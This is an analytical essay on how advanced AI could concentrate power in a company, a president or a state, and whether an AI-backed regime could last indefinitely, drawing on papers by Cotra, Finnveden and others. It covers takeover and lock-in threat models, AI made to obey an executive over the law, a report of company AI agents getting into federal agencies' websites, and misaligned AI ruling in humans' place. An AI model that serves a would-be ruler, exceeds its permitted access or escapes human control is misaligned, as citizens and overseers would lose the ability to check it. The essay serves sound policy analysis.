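In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says she thinks a leading company could become more powerful than states. Her argument starts from the premise that as AI gets better at finding flaws in software, committing fraud and flying drones, people will need AI to defend themselves against it. So far, several companies offer systems of similar quality, and the top few are within months of one another.

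That could change once AI does most AI research. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead has AI about 19 per cent more capable than its nearest competitor's. If faster research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its AI eight times as capable. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months would soon have far more powerful AI than any competitor. Human institutions and other AI systems might then be unable to defend against it.

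The police and the army would then have to rely on this one company. If its AI obeyed the chief executive above the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be run by double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive sees a similar scenario as one possible outcome, in which the winner could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run its rivals' AI.

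The weak point in Cotra's argument is time. In the invented example, the second company still reaches any given level only three months after the first. To escape its government, the leader would have to secure a lasting advantage within those three months. Software can spread in minutes, but a company that wants weapons also needs factories, metals and land, all of which the police can reach. Cotra says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves. If research sped up so much that three months gave the leader years' worth of progress in weapons design, or if the leader slowed its rivals down by hacking them, the government might not have time to act.

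She suggests requiring companies to sell any model that they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to verify both. The first remedy conflicts with a power to block sales, because the models that a company most wants to keep to itself may be the most dangerous to sell. Giving access only to government agencies and selected defenders would reduce that danger but increase the advantage of whoever selects them. Keeping several companies at a similar level would also help, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each of them less room for safety work.

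A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling what the models aim for and when companies release them. The leading company Cotra describes would be the obvious target, since the government has the most reason to take over the developer it depends on.

### Presidents and chief executives

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far better than the best human experts in nearly every field) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

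Most of this risk comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two given the most weight are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 percentage points. nonplus keeps that figure low mainly because a government can notice the growing power of a company in its country and step in.

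These figures are one person's judgements. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence is built this century, which would give a small group something powerful enough to replace everyone else's cooperation, and that developers solve the control problem, which would ensure that it obeys them. Someone who thought the first 80 per cent likely, and the second 50 per cent likely if the first happened, would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 9 per cent.

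The low figure for companies depends mostly on how well governments notice and respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a company becomes able to challenge its government in 20 per cent of possible futures, and that the government stops it in 60 per cent of those cases. The company would then go unstopped in 8 per cent of futures. If the government stopped it in only 30 per cent of those cases, the figure would be 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that nonplus gives to all the other routes together. In Cotra's scenario of very fast progress, governments would often fail to stop the company.

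A head of government is still more likely than a chief executive to end up with concentrated power, probably with a company's help. Presidents already command soldiers and police, and people are used to obeying them. In the 2026 dispute, the government shut one of the world's leading AI companies out of military work within two weeks of the company's refusal, and the company could only sue. A chief executive with the same ambitions would have to build an armed force, or subvert an existing one, before anybody intervened. A president can offer contracts and quick approvals to a willing company or threaten an unwilling one, so the powers that keep companies from seizing control also make it easier for a president to get their help.

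Governments have shown that they can punish AI companies, but not that they can monitor them. It took outside researchers to discover that OpenAI's agents had got into two federal agencies' websites. Giving the government better information would make a takeover by a company less likely, but if auditors reported only to the White House, that information would also help a president who wanted the AI for himself. Under the September commitment, auditors report only to the companies' own boards. If their reports also went to Congress, including the minority party, people who depend on neither the president nor the company could raise the alarm.

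## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

Other states also limit a ruler's power. They can shelter his opponents, refuse to sell him chips or go to war with him, so even a government with complete control at home has to take them into account. A large enough lead in AI might change that. The argument has four steps, and each has its own conditions:

| Step | What has to be true |
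|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | AI can do nearly all of the work, and there are enough chips to test its ideas |
| A small lead widens | Rivals can't quickly steal or copy the results, and more research keeps paying off |
| The lead becomes weapons, industry or intelligence | The leader can build and test things before rivals catch up |
| These become command over other states | Rivals can neither stop the leader in time nor deter it with nuclear weapons |

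A state that completed all four would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all others combined. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition, which also requires that the state could keep that position indefinitely. They think it is not at all clear that this will be possible.

### Three months at ten times the speed

Suppose that two countries do AI research at the same pace and one is three months ahead. It builds AI that makes its research ten times faster. By the time its rival builds the same AI three months later, the leader has done research that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Both then work at the new speed, so the leader stays that much research ahead, although its lead in calendar time is still three months.

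Theft would shrink this lead. If spies copied the leader's best model once a month, the rival would never be more than a month behind, which equals ten months of progress at the old pace. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A rival can also learn from what the leader publishes or sells, and skip the approaches that failed. If two-thirds of the leader's 30 months went into failed approaches, the rival could make the same progress in one calendar month instead of three.

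A tenfold speed-up is also optimistic for research that needs physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development. If AI speeds up three quarters of the work tenfold and the rest not at all, a month's research takes 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325 months. Research is about three times faster, so a three-month lead is worth about nine months of research without AI.

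The returns to research may also diminish. If both countries already have ten years of research behind them, another 30 months of research adds a quarter to the leader's total. If each further step in capability requires doubling that total, the leader is about a third of a step ahead.

Factories may take the longest. AI might design a missile interceptor in a week, but if the factory takes two years to build, a rival that gets the design three months later can have its own interceptors only three months after the leader.

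Real gaps in late 2026 are about as long as the one in this example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January. The gap is longer for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

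A government with no AI company of its own can run a model only a few months behind the best public one, if it has the chips. This lag does not measure the gap between the United States and China, because it leaves out closed Chinese models and the stronger models American companies have not released. Two states with equally good models can still be very unequal, since the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. A handful of American companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the American lead may rest more on chips than on models. That would make the lead more durable, because spies cannot copy a data centre as they can a model.

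### Growth that widens the gap

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster, without governments thinking ten times faster to keep up. The Manhattan Project would have taken three months from its launch to Hiroshima, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

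The paper's argument about concentration among states starts from how economies grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is ahead on the same path stays ahead by the same proportion. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the proportion rises too. In the paper's toy example, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one country is a single unit of time ahead of another. The ratio between them is

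e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

so the leader's economy is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. Neither country has done anything to hold the other back. But the example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, whereas countries such as South Korea caught up quickly by adopting technology that others had developed.

Robots could produce this kind of growth by building more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a robot that costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and brings in $250,000 a year. It would pay for itself in under six months, so its owners could double their stock about twice a year by reinvesting everything. At that rate, a three-month lead would give a country 41 per cent more robots than its rival, a useful advantage but hardly dominance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that fruit flies can double their biomass in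 less than a week, as a hint of what is physically possible rather than a forecast. If robots doubled weekly, the same lead would give the country about 8,000 times as many robots as its rival. The argument therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the initial lead.

A leading state could also make its advantage last by claiming things before others can, such as rare minerals, sites for solar farms on the high seas, or resources in space. It might dominate other countries without attacking them or even making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that autocracies could win such a contest because they can force people to save more and can ignore environmental rules. If one country or coalition became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, they write, it could become a de facto world government.

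### Nuclear weapons

A country with a far larger economy still has reason to fear a poorer one that can destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls nuclear deterrence a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on others. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to retaliate.

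*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike wipes out the rival's arsenal, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so winning has to be worth more than

V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attack makes sense only if victory is worth more than 910 when π, the chance of success, is 10 per cent. When π is 95 per cent, victory needs to be worth only a little over 6. AI could therefore weaken deterrence by raising π.

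Even an attacker with a high chance of destroying each warhead is unlikely to destroy all of them if the rival has hundreds. Suppose the rival has 400 warheads and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average 20 would survive, and the chance that none survives is about one in 800 million. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate above 99.8 per cent for each warhead. Rodriguez likewise writes in the summary of the interview that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

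The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails separately. But a cyberattack on the command system might disable all of them at once, and AI might find every submarine or make missile defence nearly perfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports these fears, along with the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could endanger deterrence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have so far had time to protect their arsenals because weapons improved slowly, and that automated military research could take that time away.

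Even then, a president would have to risk losing several cities because an AI system predicted that an attack nobody could rehearse would work. Nuclear weapons probably do rule out the conquest of a major nuclear power for now, and perhaps for a long time. But only nine countries have them, and most of the rest have no nuclear-armed ally. They are also much less help against other kinds of domination, because a country cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over another country buying up its industries or refusing to sell it AI.

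### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears domination could try to stop its rival first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could lead to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their main example of what would trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If the rival carried on, the state would escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

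Unlike nuclear retaliation, this sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. MIRI, an institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states could recognise the right moment. AI is taking over research gradually, so there may be no single day when a rival clearly crosses the line. Developers often cannot predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack.

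MIRI also argues that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both countries kept going.

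Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections, recursive self-improvement by AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. Data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily. A threat can also deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war, whether or not states adopt their proposal.

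The objection about delay is weaker than it seems, because a country with a three-month lead falls behind if sabotage delays it by four months. The difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing is a more serious objection, because a government might mistake an ordinary training run for a recursion and bomb a nuclear power's data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better protection against hacking could leave missile strikes as the only threat available. Secrecy and tight security also mean that fewer people know what a project is doing, which helps anyone at home who wants to misuse it.

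In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that states rely on resilience instead of sabotage. A country that can withstand what a rival's AI might do to it has less reason to race or to attack.

### Whether a democracy should try to win

The case for a democratic lead is that somebody will probably build superintelligence, and a country that holds back may end up at the mercy of one that does not. Dario Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but they illustrate the force of this argument with a hypothetical example. If the United States builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that it loses control of it. If it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it. If Washington considers those two outcomes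 equally bad, building it is the safer choice. Supporters can also point out that the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. By nonplus's estimate, an autocracy pulling ahead is one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It accepts the assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But those assumptions give rivals strong reason to steal the technology or attack before it is finished. Theft would erase the lead, and war becomes more likely if rivals can't steal the technology. The very fast progress needed to produce such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the AI. If the project succeeded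 anyway, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They would also have built the AI quickly and in secret, with little chance for the public or Congress to set limits.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, a state can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, so even weak evidence that the other side will hold back would be enough.

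This result depends on winning alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did. The country as a whole might value it at 2, since it bears the risks of war and lost control. A president who expected superintelligence to free him from Congress and the courts might value it at 12. The rulers most likely to misuse a lead are therefore also the hardest to talk out of racing.

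If a democracy leading in AI promised not to threaten other states' survival, its rivals might not believe it. Patell and Guest point out that the leaders who made the promise may be out of office by the time their country gains the advantage, and that having so much power could change what any leader wants. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

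Both sides identify a real danger, and which is greater depends largely on who controls the leading project. If one president could direct it alone, its lead would protect Americans from the Chinese government but not from that president. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government controls everything it needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan already have some leverage, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. That leverage would restrain the US government only if they were willing to use it against the country they rely on for defence.

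## Whether an AI-backed regime could last indefinitely

A government that escaped every check on its power would have to keep escaping them, and most autocracies have not done so for long. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with over a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. They define a regime by the basic rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so one regime can have several leaders. In Iran, for example, the Shah and his father led one regime, and the clerics who took over in 1979 set up another.

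### How autocratic regimes end

Some kinds of autocracy last much longer than others. In a typical year, about 2 per cent of monarchies fell, compared with about 13 per cent of military regimes. When a dictator fell, the dictatorship survived about half the time.

The ways autocracies fall have changed. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extended the data to 2017. Coups ended roughly a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16 per cent. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended only about 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent. The paper describes elections as tied with protests after 2000, but a magazine article by the same researchers that year counts 19 regimes that lost power through elections and 10 that fell to protests. Many of those elections followed mass protests, which may explain the difference. Civil wars, invasions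 and rule changes by insiders account for most of the rest.

Over a longer period, protest looks less dominant. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Coups were the most common cause of breakdown, followed by changes that the people in charge directed themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. A leader's natural death was the rarest cause. Regimes also tend to fall in waves. About 20 per cent broke down in 1848, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in any given year between 1880 and the First World War. A ruler who looks safe in a quiet decade may therefore still fall in the next wave.

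In more than half of the autocratic regime breakdowns that Geddes and her colleagues recorded, another autocracy took over. Fewer than one in five forced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. A new dictator would inherit his predecessor's cameras, files and AI models, so a country could stay under AI-backed rule even if no single regime lasted.

### Which ways out AI could close

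| Way out | How AI could narrow it | What could keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Machines replace soldiers, and software watches officers | The few people who control the machines turn on the ruler |
| Mass protest | Police find organisers early, and machines do not refuse to fire | Nobody knows how many people would join once a protest starts |
| Lost election | Chatbots and state media promote the ruler | He overestimates his popularity and allows a real vote |
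| Foreign force | A large lead in AI deters or defeats rivals | Control at home does not protect him from a stronger state |
| Failed succession | Better medicine extends his life, or AI serves his aims after his death | He has to trust an heir or a machine |
| Reform from within | Software identifies officials who want change | The ruler himself wants change |

A regime can also end in several of these ways at once. Yahya Jammeh had ruled the Gambia for 22 years when he lost an election in December 2016. He refused to leave, but went into exile the following month after neighbouring states sent in troops. Better control of his own army would have helped him against opponents in the Gambia, but not against Senegal's troops.

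AI could make succession harder. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that one-man rule lengthens the life of military-led regimes but shortens that of party-led ones. A party gives its leaders a way to choose a successor. If AI lets a ruler govern without the party, he may be safer while he lives but leave nobody who can take over.

Of the ways a regime can end, reform from within is the hardest to prevent, because the person with the most control decides on it. Mikhail Gorbachev controlled the KGB, the army and the party when he began to loosen Soviet rule. With better surveillance, he would have known more about his opponents and might have used it against the hardliners who tried to remove him in 1991.

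### What surveillance has done for rulers so far

Autocracies last longer than they used to. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 since then. They attribute part of this increase to digital tools. Of 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed. On average, the survivors had used significantly more digital repression, such as online censorship, monitoring and internet shutdowns, than those that fell.

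This is weak evidence that digital tools kept these regimes in power. In their working paper, the same researchers call the link between digital repression and durability small and statistically insignificant. The mix of regimes has also changed. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but under 10 per cent by the time they wrote. Military regimes fall fastest, so the average durability of autocracies would have risen even without digital repression.

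The effect on protest is better supported. Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, the risk of protest fell the following year. Their example is Cambodia. After a disputed election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team". Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also beat and jailed people, and in 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party.

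Recent cases suggest that surveillance alone does not decide whether a government survives:

| Government | Some of the surveillance it had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, 2020 | Software to identify protesters from video | Survived: the police stayed loyal and Russia backed the president |
| Iran, 2022 | Street cameras and phone tracking | Survived: security forces killed hundreds of people |
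| Bangladesh, 2024 | A national centre for intercepting calls and internet traffic | Fell: the army would not enforce a curfew against huge crowds |
| Syria, 2024 | Several secret police agencies and internet monitoring | Fell: the army dissolved within two weeks of a rebel attack |
| Nepal, 2025 | Street cameras in Kathmandu | Fell: the prime minister resigned the day after police killed 19 protesters |
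| Venezuela, 2024–26 | A phone app for reporting protesters | Survived protests, but lost its president to a foreign raid |

Nepal's government was elected, and its fall did not end the country's democracy. Its attempt to control information by banning 26 social media platforms helped set off the protests. In Bangladesh, the United Nations estimated that up to 1,400 people died in the crackdown. Sheikh Hasina's government knew who was marching by then, but it ran out of soldiers willing to stop them. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had informers everywhere, but his badly paid conscripts went home, and his allies Russia, Iran and Hezbollah were too weak or too busy to rescue him.

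In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro's security services arrested about 2,000 people after the disputed 2024 election, and the protests faded. In January 2026, American forces seized Maduro in Caracas. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, so the raid did not immediately remove his government.

The rulers who lost power in these six cases seldom lacked information. Six cases are too few to show how often surveillance works, and none of these governments had AI that could read every citizen's messages or machines that could replace its infantry. An AI system that replaced soldiers as well as monitoring citizens might have kept Hasina in power, but it would not have kept American helicopters out of Caracas.

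### The arithmetic of survival

If even one way for a regime to end remains, it matters more the longer the regime is supposed to last. If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its average lifespan is 1/p years. A constant annual risk of about 5 per cent would produce the median lifespan of 14 years that Geddes and her colleagues found.

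| Yearly risk of ending | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 8% | Practically none |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.5% | 90% |

Suppose the regime's 5 per cent annual risk of falling consists of 1.5 percentage points from coups, 1.2 from protests, 1.3 from elections, 0.5 from foreign force, and 0.5 from failed successions and reform. If AI eliminated the first three risks, the total would drop to 1 per cent a year, and the regime's average life would rise from 20 years to 100. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about one in 23,000.

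The calculation also shows that a regime's early survival is weak evidence that it will last indefinitely. Regimes with a risk of 0.5 per cent and 0.01 per cent would both probably survive their first half-century, so observers could not tell them apart during that time.

Assuming a constant risk of collapse is a simplification, since the risk could rise or fall. If AI made history run ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, and political upheavals sped up with it, a yearly risk of 5 per cent would become 40 per cent. A ruler would then need much better protection just to reach old age. But a regime might also get safer as it learns. If its yearly risk started at 5 per cent and halved every ten years, it would have about a 47 per cent chance of never ending. A regime could therefore last indefinitely without being perfectly secure at the start, but it would have to keep reducing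 every remaining risk, including those from outside and from its own leaders.

### Caplan's account of stable totalitarianism

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter published in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan asks what could allow a totalitarian regime to last indefinitely. Totalitarian governments try to turn people into willing servants of their rulers. Caplan argues that most of the brutality of the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist governments served that aim, and that they needed only a small fraction of it to hold on to power. A regime could therefore give up mass killing and stay in power.

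Caplan notes on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. He thinks succession was the main reason for both changes, since the new leaders did not share the old ones' zeal. Writing from the point of view of an imagined totalitarian, he also blames the outside world, because Soviet party members could see that people in freer countries were "richer and happier" and lost faith in their own system.

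If those were the obstacles, a regime whose leader did not age, in a world with no freer countries, would have overcome both. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand (reproduced in Econlib, 2008). He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, but the gap between them shows how much he thinks rival countries matter.

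There is some evidence against Caplan's emphasis on succession. *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper that builds on his chapter, cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer if nobody aged. Natural death was also the rarest cause of regime breakdown in the data since 1789. But Caplan is explaining how a leader's death can change a ruling party's goals even if the party stays in power. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so by the usual definition its regime never ended, yet Deng took it in a direction Mao would hardly have recognised.

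Caplan wrote before useful language models existed. In *Stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours lists advanced AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber warfare as technologies that might soon make a lasting totalitarian regime possible, but considers this outcome less likely than some other catastrophes.

### Preserving a regime's aims for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that permanence is possible. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it does not assume superintelligence. The paper argues that people could use such AI to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It says little about how likely anyone is to do so.

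To last indefinitely, a regime would first have to preserve its original purpose. Written rules do this badly, since nobody can ask a constitution's long-dead drafters about gene editing. A regime could instead store an AI that had spent years learning its founders' views, or a digital copy of a founder's brain if that becomes possible, and consult it on new questions.

Computers can preserve such a file almost perfectly by comparing copies. Suppose that three computers each hold a copy of an instruction, and that each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of corrupting it in a given year. Once a year they compare copies and restore whatever the majority holds. The majority can be wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

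3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. Over a million years, that would still mean about three failures. With five copies, the yearly chance drops to about 1 in 100 million, and the chance of any failure in a million years to about 1 per cent. Two more computers are a low price for that, and real error-correcting codes are far more efficient than simple copying.

An institution's aims must be carried out as well as remembered, and human officials have aims of their own. In the paper's scenario, AI systems that share the institution's values do all the work it depends on. The authors think this would require solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. The systems would not have to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because an institution that already dominated the world could ban faster rivals. It could also spend years examining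 a single model.

These systems would still have to learn about the world, and learning might change their goals. The institution could limit this by often resetting them to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and see whether they agreed. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and stop them if they did anything the original would have found outrageous.

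Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. If it kept everything it needed in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe could destroy it. The paper cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently ruining humanity. AI systems would be hardier than people, because they don't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun. The institution would also need to watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. According to the paper, it could assign an AI to watch each human being for a small part of its income.

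By their own account, the arguments about memory and survival are solid, and the one about keeping AI systems loyal is less certain.

### Where the argument could fail

The calculation with three computers works only if they fail independently. If one error in a hundred comes from a flaw that all the copies share, such as a bug in the software that compares them, the chance of losing every copy at once is 10 in a million each year, however many copies there are. The authors accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware errors. They name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about outside threats, because a centralised system may be open to hacks that a divided world would survive. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* similarly argues that existing autocracies' dependence on digital control will become a fatal weakness. Making the copies different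 from one another would reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but AI systems that differ enough to avoid one may also interpret the founders' intentions differently.

Even a perfectly preserved aim needs interpretation. A regime founded "to protect the workers" would have to decide what that requires once nobody works. It could ask a stored copy of its founder, but a copy that had been inactive for 300 years would know only what it was told, so its answer would depend on whoever briefed it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that copies could choose the briefings for one another and compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, the institution could refuse to consider the question or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technology altogether. That might well work for a while, but it would leave the institution less able to deal with anything it had not foreseen.

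Alignment may fail. One reply is that this wouldn't bring back ordinary politics, because AI systems with other aims would probably rule instead. That is a reasonable defence of the larger argument about the future, but the prospect gives a dictator a strong reason not to start, because he would be risking everything he has to secure a future he won't see.

The argument about enemies also starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Nuclear weapons, spies and rival AI companies make that dominance difficult to achieve. The paper supposes that a large majority of the world's powers might agree to set the institution up. Without such an agreement, a single country with loyal machines and perfect memory could still lose a war.

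Elites could split before the system is finished, because each general or minister would have to help build something that would make him permanently unnecessary. One proposed solution is for rivals to write a compromise into an AI system that would enforce it on all of them, so nobody would have to trust anyone else's promise. But they would have to agree on the terms while any of them could still walk out, and each would want his own engineers to check the code.

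The ruler faces a similar choice. If he can still edit the stored aims, so can whoever replaces or captures him, and the aims aren't locked in. If he can't, he has handed his country to a machine that will overrule him when he changes his mind. People who have fought their way to absolute power might not accept that. But Geddes and her colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing office, so some might still prefer the machine to a successor they didn't trust.

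The best reply to all these objections is that nobody has to lock anything in at once. A ruler could make the regime stable enough to be safe for 20 years, use those years to secure another 100, and decide only later what to make permanent. The risk would then fall over time, as in the arithmetic above, without anyone having to plan for a million years. But this requires a long line of leaders to continue the project, and any of them could stop. The paper explains why rebels outside the institution would fail, but the people inside could still change its course unless they chose to give up the power to do so.

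### Locking in good institutions

The same methods could protect things worth keeping. Finnveden and his co-authors mention basic human rights, democratic decision-making and a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They also argue that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later, because a world open to every possible change could also become a permanent tyranny. They suggest an institution that only a few approved causes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change.

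Some constitutions already lock in a few principles. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans seem to regret this. Its drafters adopted the rule after Hitler had used legal means to destroy the previous republic.

One objection is that people are poor judges of which of their values deserve to last. The men who wrote the American constitution protected a few things from amendment, including each state's equal vote in the Senate, which is still protected, and the right to import slaves, which was protected until 1808. If they had been able to make their whole settlement permanent, most Americans would never have got the vote. Leaving room for moral reflection is meant to avoid this, but somebody has to decide which changes count as reflection and which as corruption, and in 1787 the same men would have decided.

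Another objection is that an institution that could guarantee human rights forever would need forces that nobody could defeat and enough surveillance to spot anyone trying. Germany's rule depends on judges, soldiers and voters, who could all refuse to accept a bad reading of it. If AI systems enforced it instead, a government that changed how they interpreted "democracy" would face no such resistance. There is also a worry about the AI systems themselves. If they turn out to have experiences that matter morally, an institution that keeps testing and resetting them could be a catastrophe even if it protected every human right on its list.

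## What existing international law requires of states

Signing a treaty is a less drastic way to protect rights from future governments than building loyal AI systems. But a treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and the government whose power it limits also interprets it, carries it out and can usually withdraw. Trade agreements work despite this because a country that breaks one hurts its partners, who can retaliate with tariffs. When a government spies on its own dissidents, foreign exporters don't lose money, so other states have much less reason to respond.

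### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature a framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Parties must take measures that "seek to ensure" that AI does not undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. People whose rights an AI system could significantly affect should be able to get enough information to contest its decisions.

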